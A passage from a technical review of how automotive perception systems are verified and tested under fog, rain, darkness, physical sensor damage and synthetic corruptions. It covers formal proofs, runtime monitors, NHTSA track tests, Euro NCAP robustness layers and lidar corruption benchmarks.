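A better approach is to describe the physical change with a few numbers and let the verifier vary them. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do this for camera movement. When a camera moves, the image of a flat object such as a traffic sign changes according to an exact geometric formula. They use this formula to calculate how much each pixel can change over a range of camera positions and angles, and pass these limits to a verifier. The method assumes that nothing hides the object and that the lens distortion is known. The formula also holds for objects with depth, such as pedestrians, if the camera turns without changing position.

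*veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, models blur by placing a small network in front of the detector. The small network imitates the sensor manufacturer's blur formula, so the verifier varies only the target's position, its intensity and the spread of the blur. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checks two steering networks under image changes such as motion blur. NvidiaNet violated a specification that the other network satisfied, and each check took less than a second.

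The work closest to weather is by Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained small networks in the CARLA driving simulator to steer directly from camera images, which combines perception and control in one network. At points along two roads, they rendered a clear image and a matching one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined a continuous range of images between the two:

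*x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear)*, with *s* from 0 to 1.

The verifier now has one unknown number per location instead of thousands of pixels. It calculates how far the steering can drift from its value on the clear image, averages this along the road, and compares the average with the drift that would take the car out of its lane.

On the highway, the proofs agreed with the simulated drives in all six cases that involved fog, night or low sun. On the other road, a network trained in all conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it. The verifier allows the fog's strength to vary from place to place in the worst possible pattern, which would not occur in a normal drive.

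For a network trained only on clear images, testing only at full strength would have missed drift above the permitted amount. In full fog, its calculated average drift was 0.69 times that amount, but at 41% strength it was 1.01 times. In low sun, it was 0.37 times at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%. Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. But the explanation is incomplete, because those drives took place at full strength, where the calculated drift was within the limit. They have not yet run drives at the intermediate strengths.

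Blended images are also an imperfect model of thinner fog. In the standard model, light from an object fades exponentially with distance. If dense fog lets through 20% of the light from a distant car, fog half as dense lets through about 45%. An equal blend of the clear and dense-fog images shows the car as if 60% got through. Ghalan and colleagues tried a fog formula, but the network reacted far more strongly to the images it produced than to the simulator's fog. They left out rain because blending two fixed images cannot reproduce its random changes over time.

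### Verifying a small monitor instead

Developers can also leave the network unproved and check its output with a small conventional program, to which all the ISO 26262 methods apply. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, call their version of this approach FAME. An engineer writes a safety rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements may change over time. One of their examples is:

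*G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⟹ F[0,0.1](conf > 0.8))*

A rule can require that whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 m away, the confidence score must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 s. A code generator turns such a rule into a monitor that reads the network's labels, boxes and scores and reports violations. For each frame, the monitor does a fixed amount of work per condition in the rule, and its memory use depends on the length of the rule's time window, so both its running time and memory use are much easier to bound than those of a typical network.

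Yang and Wang tested a monitor in CARLA with YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. Their rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector, and less than 1 MB of memory. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In another 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed in 31 and the monitor caught 29 (93.5%). In one failure, low sun made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian who had been close to the car vanished from the detector's output without leaving the area.

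Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6% of scenarios, and the interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. The study covers one detector and one type of rule, all in simulation.

The high detection rate is also partly a result of the study's design. Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector's output broke the same safety rule that the monitor checks. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had given the pedestrian another label, such as "statue", with high confidence. The monitor could also miss a pedestrian whom the detector never finds at all. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that forbids the label "statue" for a true pedestrian, but applying it on the road would require independent evidence, for example from lidar, of which objects are pedestrians.

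They also suggest that a monitor verified to level B could support a network in a level D function. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a level D requirement between two independent parts, but if one part meets only level B, the other must also meet level B. A network with no integrity level would need a level D monitor. A monitor that reads only the network's output is also hardly independent of the network.

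The following table shows which methods can find common perception failures. Robustness tests here include tests on altered images and formal proofs about sets of images.

| Failure | Software verification | Robustness tests | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in the wrong unit | Requirements-based test finds it | May show poor results without revealing the cause | Plausibility check catches large errors |
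| Memory error with too many boxes | Static analysis can find it | Find it only if a test scene is crowded enough | Can detect a crash, but may miss corrupted data |
| Old frame treated as new | Fault injection finds it | Usually miss it, because recordings supply fresh frames | Timestamp check catches it |
| Compressed network loses objects | Back-to-back test finds it on the inputs used | Find it if they use the compressed version | Catches it only if the output breaks a rule |
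| Pedestrian missed in fog | Does not address it | Find it at the strengths tested or within the proved range | Can catch a vanished pedestrian, but may miss one never detected |
| Dirt hides part of the view | Checks only the code that responds to a dirt warning | Show how much dirt the network tolerates | Image-quality check or second sensor may catch it |
| Unfamiliar object | Does not address it | Find it only if the tests include such an object | OOD detector may catch it |
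| Pedestrian confidently labelled "statue" | Does not address it | Find it only if a labelled test contains the case | Needs independent evidence, such as lidar |

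## Testing physically degraded sensors

Software verification starts with the data a sensor delivers, so it can't show how a scratched windscreen or a badly repaired bumper affects light and radio waves before they reach the sensor. To find out, testers have to put damaged parts in front of real sensors.

In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) tested physically degraded sensors for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The Virginia Tech team surveyed damage on used cars, copied it onto test panels and graded its severity, then tested individual sensors on a track and finally complete vehicles. They focused on lasting damage because vehicles stay in use for so long (their average age was 12.1 years in 2021). A separate NHTSA project covers rain and lighting.

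### From scrapyard to test panel

The team interviewed carmakers and suppliers, then searched scrapyards and repair shops for damaged parts. It found, among other things, a scratched bumper and a slightly misaligned radar with insects stuck to it, but these finds covered only a narrow range of damage. The team therefore also made samples with worse damage than any it had found. The tests can show what a given amount of damage does, but not how many cars have that much damage.

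The testers reproduced each kind of damage on a flat panel that they could slide in front of any sensor. Sandblasted acrylic represented pits and scratches, and clear silicone sealant represented tree sap. For radar, some panels carried body filler with aluminium mesh, as in a poor bumper repair, and others carried spruce needles. The testers had first compared clean panel materials with real windscreens and bumpers and found no statistical difference in sensor output.

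The team began with many more combinations than they could test on a track. Their targets were a traffic cone, a speed sign, a car and a pedestrian at 20, 40 and 60 m. To choose which types of damage to keep, they calculated how much each type changed the sensor's output. For lidar, they reduced 35 candidate statistics to five, including the mean strength of the returns and the variation in their number. They scaled the absolute change in each statistic to between 0 and 1 and averaged the five into a score. Plain body filler ranked fourth for radar, but the team left it out because its effects resembled those of filler with mesh, which ranked second.

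The pedestrian's clothing absorbed much of the laser light and returned only a weak signal, so the team dropped the pedestrian from the later tests. The results below therefore apply only to cars, which are easier to detect. Developers of a system that brakes for pedestrians would have to repeat the tests with them.

### Grading severity

For each kind of damage, the testers defined low, medium and high levels:

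| Damage | Sensors | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandblasting | Camera, lidar | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
| Shellac | Camera, lidar | 3 coats | 6 coats | 12 coats |
| Epoxy | Radar | 1.6 mm | 3.2 mm | 4.8 mm |
| Blacktop sealant | Radar | 3.2 mm | 4.8 mm | 6.4 mm |

Another laboratory can follow these recipes, but they don't specify how much signal a panel blocks. In the later vehicle tests, one car made fewer lane-marking errors with 12 coats of shellac than with three or six. Stowe and colleagues noticed fewer air bubbles in the thickest coating and suspect that bubbles distorted the light in the thinner ones.

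Measuring the finished panel would give a more reliable scale. Testers can measure the share of light that the panel transmits and scatters for a camera or lidar, and the signal loss in decibels for a radar.

### Testing the sensors on a track

Testers need to measure the bare sensor before they cover it. In one study, a long-range 24 GHz radar never tracked a parked car while the test car weaved towards it at 35 mph (56 km/h), even with no panel in front of the radar. Without that baseline, the team could have blamed the coatings. A run with a clean panel would also have separated the effect of the damage from any effect of the panel itself, but the study didn't include one.

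For the driving tests, the team mounted two cameras, four lidars and four radars on the roof of a car and recorded them together. The team sometimes counts five radars, because one produces separate near and far data. The second camera produced too much raw data for the team to process, so the camera results come from only one camera.

The target was an identical car. Both cars carried differential GPS, which located them to within 10 cm independently of the sensors under test. In a "range sweep", the test car approached the moving target and then dropped back, to more than 180 m in the faster version. In a "lane slalom", it weaved towards the parked target, so the target moved from side to side in each sensor's view.

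With a car 13 m ahead of a 128-beam lidar, heavy sandblasting cut the number of returned points from 2,050 to 62 and their mean intensity from 24.1 to 4.9. At about the same distance, a cheaper solid-state lidar returned 495 points when uncovered, 428 through light sealant, 454 through medium sealant, 303 through heavy sealant and 172 through light tint.

Small differences between these counts mean little. In another comparison, the same uncovered solid-state lidar returned 666 points from about 13 m. That differs from the other clean measurement by 171 points, while light and medium sealant removed only 67 and 41. To rank light damage, testers need repeated runs of both the clean and the damaged sensor. The ranking can also change with distance. Tint was the worst of the light coatings at 13 m, but sandblasting was the worst over the whole sweep and cut the returns at 20 m from about 270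 to 150.

Most coatings did not change the camera's maximum detection range. Shellac was the main exception. At all three levels, it kept the camera from detecting the target car in three of the four manoeuvres, a total of nine trials.

The aluminium mesh affected the 24 GHz radars more than the 77 GHz radars because 24 GHz waves are longer (12.5 mm, compared with 3.9 mm at 77 GHz). Radio waves generally do not pass through holes smaller than their wavelength, and the holes in the mesh measured 3 to 4 mm. The same bumper repair could therefore be tolerable on one car and block the radar on another, depending on the radar's frequency.

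Position errors were large even without damage. In the fast slalom, the average error was about 0.8 m for the short-range 77 GHz radar, 1.7 m for the 24 GHz one, and 3 m for both the camera and the cheapest lidar. Some coatings left the error unchanged. With others, such as epoxy on the 77 GHz radar, the error didn't rise steadily with severity, and the differences between severity levels may just be normal variation.

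A clean sensor can also give wrong readings. When the team moved a camera to a similar car with a slightly different windscreen angle, the camera misplaced the target by a few metres and detected it later than before. The position error was largest at long range.

### How damage can improve the figures

Some coatings made the measurements look better. The short-range 24 GHz radar tracked the target more often in the fast range sweep with the heaviest layer of filler and mesh than with the light or medium layer. Its average position error also fell as the layer got heavier.

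Stowe and colleagues suggest that a heavy coating blocks weak reflections and leaves the strongest ones, which most likely come from the target. Suppose a lidar receives eight returns from a car ahead. Four strong ones from the number plate lie at 20.0, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.1 m, and four weak ones from the sloping rear window and roof lie at 20.6, 21.0, 21.5 and 22.0 m. The standard deviation of all eight distances is 0.72 m. If dirt removes the four weak returns, it drops to 0.05 m, so the measurements appear much more precise even though the sensor has lost half its data about the car.

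With a pedestrian in dark clothes, all the returns may be weak, and the same coating could remove every one of them.

Averages of signal strength can mislead in the same way. In the fast slalom, a light layer of spruce needles raised the average reflection recorded by the short-range 24 GHz radar from about −6 to +8 decibels relative to one square metre, a 25-fold increase. Medium filler and mesh lowered it to about −18, or one-sixteenth of the original. (The study gives these changes as 172% and 82%, which do not fit the logarithmic decibel scale.) The needles cannot have added energy to the radar beam, so the average probably rose because the weakest reflections dropped out of it. Sealant can also act as a lens and increase the signal a sensor receives.

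A tester should therefore never report the spread, error or mean strength of the returns without their number.

### Testing the complete vehicle

The team then fitted the panels to production cars. To test braking, they covered the radar of three cars and drove each at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a soft dummy car.

Vehicle 1 neither warned the driver nor braked in 6 of its 14 tests with a coated radar. Steel-filled epoxy disabled both functions at every level, blacktop sealant from the medium level up, and filler with mesh and spruce needles only at the highest. Vehicles 2 and 3 warned and braked in all 15 of their tests. Adaptive cruise control kept working on all three cars, perhaps because following a moving car leaves more time to detect it. All three cars combine radar with a camera, which the testers left uncovered, so a pass doesn't prove that the radar still detected anything.

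Lane keeping deteriorated more gradually. The testers covered the cameras of Vehicles 1 and 3, filmed the dashboards and compared the displayed lane lines with the real ones. Shellac reduced accuracy on both cars, while tint seriously reduced it only on Vehicle 1. These results are weak evidence, because the team did only one drive in each condition. Even with a clear view, Vehicle 1 failed to detect the dashed yellow line on its left about 60% of the time.

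Damage thus led to shutdown, reduced performance or no effect, depending on the car. Several manufacturers had told the team that their cars check their sensors and switch a function off when the check fails. These checks can be slow. With the thickest steel-filled epoxy on its radar, Vehicle 1 displayed a fault message and switched off its braking and cruise functions only after about three test runs, or 15 minutes. At 40 km/h, a car covers 10 km in that time, during which the driver has no reason to think that emergency braking is unavailable.

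Vehicle 3 displayed warnings although its emergency braking worked in every test, while Vehicle 2 displayed no warnings. Testers should therefore record warnings and loss of function separately, along with the time from covering the sensor to the first message. They should also restart the car with the cover still in place to see whether the message returns. The Virginia Tech team removed the panel before restarting Vehicle 1, and all functions then came back.

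A car may also give no warning when a sensor works normally but points the wrong way, according to American Automobile Association guidance that Stowe and colleagues cite.

### Varying the scene for a clean sensor

Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for new cars in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in January 2026. A layer is one controlled change to a standard test, such as darkness, roadside clutter or a faster target. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, explains that carmakers had been able to tune their systems to a few fixed test points. The paper acknowledges that a car that copes badly with variation can still earn a good rating, because the layers make up about 10% of the score for frontal and lane-departure collisions.

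Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies the track set-ups. In one, a street-light pole 23 cm thick stands 1.0 to 1.5 m in front of the pedestrian's path and 2.5 m to the side of the car's centreline. In another, the pedestrian dummy moves at 8 km/h instead of 5. Ignoring acceleration, it covers the 4 m from its starting point to the middle of the car's path in 1.8 s instead of 2.9 s, which leaves the car less time to react.

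Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how the robustness layers that can be tested on a track affect one production camera and one long-range radar. Robots drove the test car, and satellite positioning located the target to within 2 cm. For each sensor reading, the reported object nearest to the target's true position counted as a match unless it was too far away. The detection rate was the share of readings with a match.

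Darkness had by far the largest effect. At night, the camera detected the target less often and measured its distance and speed less accurately. When the target car stood at an angle, the camera detected it less often between 100 and 150 m and made larger distance errors at closer range. The radar did not perform significantly worse in the dark. Its sideways position error changed noticeably when the target stood at an angle, while clutter and a different target speed had only small effects on its distance error. In tests with a car crossing from the side, both sensors usually failed to detect the target early enough for a useful comparison.

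The evidence from Perez and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning the control software, without buying better sensors. It covers two sensors and no rain, fog, dirt or change in the target's appearance, and the camera itself detected less in darkness. The researchers themselves expect weather and the target's appearance to have a significant effect.

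### Why weather and appearance are left to road data

Track tests need conditions that another laboratory can reproduce. Testers cannot schedule natural fog or low sun, so Euro NCAP relies on carmakers' own road data for weather and sun glare.

Unusual appearance is hard to test with dummies. The soft dummies on a test track reflect light and radio waves in ways that sensors register as a person or a car, but the networks were trained on real people and real cars. If a tester puts an unusual coat on a dummy and the camera misses the dummy, the cause could be the coat or the combination of coat and dummy, so the tester could conclude little about a real person in the same coat.

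Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) sets out the evidence carmakers should submit. For each claimed combination of a condition and a type of road user, they provide at least three video clips of three to five seconds each. They also describe their validation data, but may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance if the function remains available and the carmaker can justify the loss.

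This shows that a system can work in bad weather, but not how often it fails. Carmakers choose the clips, so a system that fails often could still produce three successes. The form records each dataset's overall detection rate without separating rain or fog from clear weather, and it has no field for rain intensity or visibility. Palao and colleagues concede that the programme is not fully independent here, and they describe the reliance on carmakers' data as transitional.

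### Weather chambers, tracks and public roads

Artificial weather offers a partial solution. In a fog chamber, for example, testers can point a lidar at two boards, one reflecting 90% of the light and the other 5%, and measure how the readings change as the fog thickens. Three kinds of test site compare as follows:

| Site | Repeatability | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog or rain chamber | High, if testers measure the weather along the sensor's path | Real sensor and real water, but drops may differ from natural rain and there is little room to drive | High to build, lower for each further test |
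| Test track | Good for vehicle movements, but wind and daylight vary | Real vehicle at speed, with artificial targets and damage | Staff, equipment and track time for every run |
| Public road | Low, because nobody can order the same shower twice | Highest | Very high for rare conditions |

Road testing for rare conditions is expensive because most of the driving yields no relevant data. If dense fog made up 0.5% of driving time, a developer would need to drive 20,000 hours to collect 100 hours of it.

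Artificial rain is easier to repeat, but the amount that falls can differ from the equipment's setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from two European facilities. At a setting of 50 mm an hour, the outdoor CARISSMA track averaged 31.2 mm an hour and the PAVIN chamber about 39 mm an hour. Two laboratories could therefore both report a test at 50 mm an hour when one had about 25% more rain than the other.

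Rain intensity also varies within a site. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m. The two test paths they recommend averaged 11.5 and 8.3 mm an hour, so moving the target a short distance can change the test conditions.

Drop size can also affect lidar results. Xia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a lidar lost points as the rain became heavier but recovered some of them at 120 mm an hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops. A developer who looked only at the rain setting could conclude that the lidar works better in extreme rain than in heavy rain.

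Testers can avoid such mistakes by measuring the weather along with the sensor output. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes a dataset recorded this way. It contains recordings from two types of lidar, a radar, a colour camera and a thermal camera in artificial rain and fog, by day and by night. The weather measurements include rain intensity, drop size, wind and visibility. Other laboratories can use them to check whether their own rain is comparable, and developers can use them to test how well software-made rain imitates the effect on each sensor.

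### When sensor and vehicle results disagree

Checking only a sensor's measurements can miss failures later in the system. In the Virginia Tech study, the coatings had little effect on the positions that the radars reported, but several of them stopped Vehicle 1 from braking. The coatings changed the strength of the reflections much more than the positions. Stowe and colleagues suggest that Vehicle 1's software may depend on signal strength to recognise a car, but they could not check this because they had no access to the software.

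Their analysis also made detection easier than it is on the road. For the lidars and some of the radars, they drew a box 1.8 times the size of the car around the target's GPS position and treated the points inside it as the target. A car in traffic would not have this box, so after heavy sandblasting its software would have to find the 62 remaining points among all the others in the scan and recognise them as a vehicle.

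Average errors similarly leave out missed detections. Suppose a clean sensor detects a car in all 100 frames with an average error of 1.0 m, and a dirty one detects it in 40 frames with an average error of 0.8 m. The dirty sensor has the smaller error but misses the car in 60% of frames. In the study's error charts, a sensor that detected nothing appears as a gap.

The Euro NCAP research contains a similar contrast. Clutter barely affected the camera and radar that Perez and colleagues tested. But in earlier trials with four complete cars, Palao and colleagues found that traffic cones along the car's path or a parked car nearby could greatly reduce some vehicles' braking. The two studies used different sensors, which may explain part of the difference. Software that takes longer to decide in a cluttered scene could also reduce braking, even with accurate sensor data.

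A vehicle can also drive well when some of its sensor data is poor. Filler with mesh significantly reduced the number of returns from several radars at close range, but Vehicles 2 and 3 still braked when the heaviest layer covered their radars. They may have relied on the uncovered camera, or the remaining radar returns may have been enough to detect one large car on an empty track. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could repeat the run with the camera covered as well, and then with a pedestrian dummy beside a parked car. Running the vehicle's own perception software on the recordings, without the GPS position, would show how far away it first detects each target.

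## Testing on corrupted recordings and in simulation

A tester can use software to add fog to an hour of labelled driving recorded in clear weather, then add thicker fog to the same recording. The cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so the labels still apply and any change in the detector's score comes from the fog. A track test can't isolate the effect of fog this way, because a second drive never repeats the first exactly. Researchers call this kind of controlled alteration a corruption and usually produce it at several severity levels. The results are only useful if the artificial fog affects the detector in much the same way as real fog.

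### How corruptions are made

The easiest corruptions to apply are image filters, which change the pixels of a finished picture. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) uses a common set of 15: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. The frost filter, for example, lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the image. These filters ignore distance, so the fog filter doesn't hide a car 80 m away any more than one 10 m away. They also don't reproduce how a camera adjusts to the scene. In a dark street, a camera lengthens its exposure and amplifies the signal, which adds blur and noise that a darkened daylight picture lacks.

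A more careful method is to use a physical model, which calculates how fog, rain or snow would affect the light travelling between the sensor and each point in a recording, based on the distance to that point. The lidar rain model in *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) fills the air with virtual drops and splits each laser beam into a cone of rays. It then alters or deletes a measured point depending on how many of the beam's rays hit a drop.

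Any error in the distances causes an error in the simulated weather. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of estimating the distance at every pixel. Filling the gaps between lidar points gave a typical error of 1.9 m, but in one street scene it put parts of the sky only 40 to 50 m away. In fog with 100 m visibility, that sky would keep about a quarter of its contrast when it should be invisible. Mohamed and Huang chose the other method, a network that estimates distance from the image alone. Its typical error was 3.9 m, but it put the sky kilometres away.

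*Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists oversimplified weather and inaccurate signal loss in rain and snow among the weaknesses of physical models. In *How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) point out that snow simulators model the flakes in the air but not the snow lying on roads and cars.

In a full simulation, the tester builds the street as well as the weather. All distances are exact, and the car can react to what it detects, so closed-loop tests are possible. *SCOPE* (2024) describes simulated rain with drops on the windscreen and streaks whose length depends on the camera's shutter speed. However, even the clear images are artificial, so a detector may fail because of the simulator's textures rather than the rain. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*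 (2023) adds that a simulator's rain setting is hard to match to a real rate such as 20 mm an hour.

Generative networks learn from real recordings how bad weather changes sensor data, then produce new examples. *WeatherGen* (2025) reports that its generated lidar scans were closer to real fog, snow and rain than those of earlier simulators. But Mohamed and Huang note that generative networks rarely offer direct control over visibility, so a tester usually can't set it to 60 m, for example. A generator may also add or remove an object, which makes the labels wrong.

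### The fog model

Most physical models of fog in camera images use a formula known as Koschmieder's law:

*I = J·t + A·(1 − t)*, with *t = exp(−βd)*

Here *I* is the brightness the camera records, *J* the brightness of the object in clear air, *A* the brightness of the fog, *d* the distance and *β* a measure of how quickly the fog removes light. The camera receives a share *t* of the object's light, and light from the fog makes up the rest of the recorded brightness. Fog adds the same amount of light to the image of two surfaces at the same distance, so it multiplies the contrast between them by *t*.

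Visibility, *V*, is the distance at which *t* falls to 5%. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives β = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. With 100 m visibility, β is 0.03 per metre, and an object 50 m away keeps exp(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast. If a coat has a brightness of 0.2 and the road behind it has a brightness of 0.5, the difference between them falls from 0.30 to 0.07.

Laser light crosses the fog twice, so fog reduces a lidar return by a factor of exp(−2βd), on top of the normal loss with distance. At 50 m in the same fog, the lidar receives exp(−3), or 5%, of its clear-air return.

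Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used these formulas to add three densities of fog to 666 scenes from the CARLA simulator. For an object 50 m away, the densities have the following effects:

| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left | Lidar return left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 5% | 0.25% |

In the densest fog, the simulated lidar returned almost no points from beyond about 36 m, the distance at which, by the formula, 1.3% of the signal remains. Fog droplets also reflect laser light back to the sensor. When this echo is stronger than the object's, the simulator replaces the object's point with a false one closer to the car.

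The formulas can also show how demanding a requirement is. The example requirement was for a car at 50 km/h to detect a pedestrian from 40 m in 60 m visibility. At that distance, 14% of the contrast and 2% of the lidar return remain.

The calculation assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere, although real fog drifts in patches. It also assumes that the fog is uniformly bright, which is reasonable by day but not at night, when headlights light up the fog directly ahead of the car. Half of the FogDrive scenes take place at night. The calculation further assumes that the same β applies to visible light and to the laser, and the formula ignores light that droplets scatter several times, which creates halos around lamps.

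Simulations that describe fog only by its visibility also assume that droplet size makes no further difference. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) tested this assumption by calculating lidar echoes from droplet sizes. In dense fog, accuracy in detecting cars was about 10% lower than when the echoes were calculated from visibility alone, so the simpler model can overstate how well a lidar system performs.

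Panwar and colleagues left the radar data unchanged because fog barely affects radar waves, which are at least 100 times as long as a fog droplet is wide.

### Benchmarks and recent results

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich applied the 15 filters at five severity levels to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to create ImageNet-C. Cityscapes-C, a version for camera images of streets, appeared the same year, and sets that include lidar followed in 2023. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C apply 27 corruptions to the camera and lidar data of two public driving datasets, and *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses both. Robo3D applies eight corruptions to lidar data at three severity levels. It includes a different dataset also called nuScenes-C, so a score on "nuScenes-C" is ambiguous unless the tester names the benchmark.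 RoboBEV covers networks that merge several camera images into a view from above. Some of these sets corrupt camera and lidar data together, so they also test sensor fusion.

Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, provide the most detailed recent results for lidar. They trained networks on clean scans to label every lidar point as road, car, person and so on, then tested them on Robo3D's corrupted scans. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of points that the network labels correctly by the number that carry the label in either the prediction or the truth, and then averages over the classes. Four of the networks scored as follows on nuScenes-C, in per cent:

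| Network | Clean | Fog | Snow | Motion blur | Crosstalk | Average of all eight corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP-NeXt | 77.1 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 34.9 | 67.3 | 59.9 |
| FRNet | 75.1 | 71.2 | 66.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
| MinkowskiNet | 73.5 | 53.6 | 40.4 | 73.4 | 26.6 | 56.4 |
| CENet | 73.3 | 67.0 | 61.6 | 58.3 | 60.9 | 55.7 |

HARP-NeXt had the best clean score but lost more than half of it under motion blur. MinkowskiNet was almost unaffected by motion blur but lost nearly two thirds of its score to crosstalk, which is interference between lidars. A developer choosing a network by its clean score would miss these weaknesses. On the embedded computer that Abou Haidar and colleagues used, none of the networks in the corruption tests could process scans as fast as the lidar delivers them, so a vehicle would also have to cope with delay.

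Panwar and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 object detector on simulated camera images of clear weather. Its mAP was 0.692 in clear weather and fell to 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 in fog with visibility of 165, 100 and 50 m. Most of the loss came from missed vehicles. Between clear weather and the densest fog, the share of vehicles found fell from 62% to 25%, while the share of detections that were correct fell only from 81% to 69%. Some of these misses were unavoidable, because the labels include vehicles up to 100 m away, and fog with 50 m visibility hides the farther ones. The dataset has no labelled pedestrians.

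### Absolute and relative robustness

Absolute robustness is the score under corruption. Relative robustness is that score divided by the clean score. If one detector falls from 70 to 42 mAP in fog and another falls from 60 to 42, they are equally accurate in fog. The second has higher relative robustness (70% versus 60%) only because its clean score was lower.

The two measures can rank networks in opposite order. In the lidar study's tests on another dataset, SemanticKITTI-C, KPConv averaged 51.5 over the eight corruptions and kept 83% of its clean score of 62.2. FRNet averaged 52.8 but kept 80% of its clean score of 66.0. A safety requirement should normally set an absolute limit, because a small percentage loss does not protect a pedestrian if the resulting score is too low. The relative figure is more useful for diagnosis, since a large drop shows which corruption to investigate.

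Robo3D's main metric, mean corruption error (mCE), compares a network with a baseline network. For each corruption, it adds up the network's errors (1 minus the score) over the three severity levels and divides the total by the baseline's. The mCE is the average of these ratios, so a value below 100% means the network did better than the baseline.

FRNet has an mCE of 103.7% on nuScenes-C when MinkowskiNet is the baseline, so it looks slightly worse than MinkowskiNet even though its average score is four points higher. This is because of motion blur, where MinkowskiNet's error is only 26.6. FRNet's error of 60.1 is 226% of that, which outweighs its large advantages in fog, snow and crosstalk. If FRNet were the baseline, MinkowskiNet would have an mCE of 121%. Since the choice of baseline changes which network looks better, a tester should ask for the scores on individual corruptions.

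Averages over classes can also hide a serious weakness. FRNet had the highest clean score on SemanticKITTI, but when Abou Haidar and colleagues merged the classes into broad groups, it scored only 55.6% on people and cyclists, compared with 83.5% for MinkowskiNet.

### Sweeping the severity

Agnihotri and colleagues tested only the middle of five severity levels, because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. Testing one level is enough to rank networks roughly, but not to find where a system starts to fail or how suddenly it does.

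A lidar study from December 2025 shows how much this can matter. Felix, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation*, altered recordings from three lidars at four severity levels. They deleted about 15% to 40% of the points, added 1 to 5 cm of noise, narrowed the field of view by 10 to 40 degrees, blocked patches of the scene and distorted the scans as if the sensor were moving. Five programs then used the data to work out the sensor's own position. One of them, FASTER-LIO, had the following average position errors in an office:

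| Lidar | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livox Avia | 0.19 m | 0.23 m | 0.30 m | 4.06 m |
| Livox Mid-360 | 0.09 m | 0.10 m | 0.11 m | 0.09 m |
| Ouster OS0-128 | 0.08 m | 0.10 m | 0.13 m | 0.18 m |

A tester who stopped at the heavy level and extended the trend would have expected an error of about 0.4 m from the Avia at the extreme level. The actual error was ten times as large. Felix and colleagues attribute the jump to the loss of too many points.

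The point of failure also depends on the software and the surroundings. With another program, FAST-LIO2, the Avia's error in the same office was only 0.41 m at the extreme level. In a second office, it was already 0.65 m at the moderate level and 1.6 m at the heavy level.

The study measures localisation, not object detection, and it doesn't model fog or rain. It shows that a lidar system can fail suddenly after a long stretch of good results, but it gives no threshold for a pedestrian detector. Because all the types of damage increased together, the study can't show which of them caused the failure.

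A sweep should use a physical scale such as metres of visibility, because "severity 3" can't be compared with a requirement. The tester first covers the whole range in coarse steps and then adds levels where the result changes from pass to fail. If the FogDrive camera detector had to reach 0.40 mAP, it would pass at 100 m visibility and fail at 50 m, so the next test would be at 75 m. The coarse steps are necessary because performance doesn't always decline steadily. In the formal proofs by Ghalan and colleagues, a steering network drifted further at 41% of full fog than in full fog. Corruptions that delete or move points at random need several runs per level, or chance differences may look like effects of severity.

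### Do synthetic results predict real ones?

Agnihotri and colleagues tested this directly for cameras. They took many networks trained on clear street scenes and compared their scores on filtered images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
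|---|---|---|
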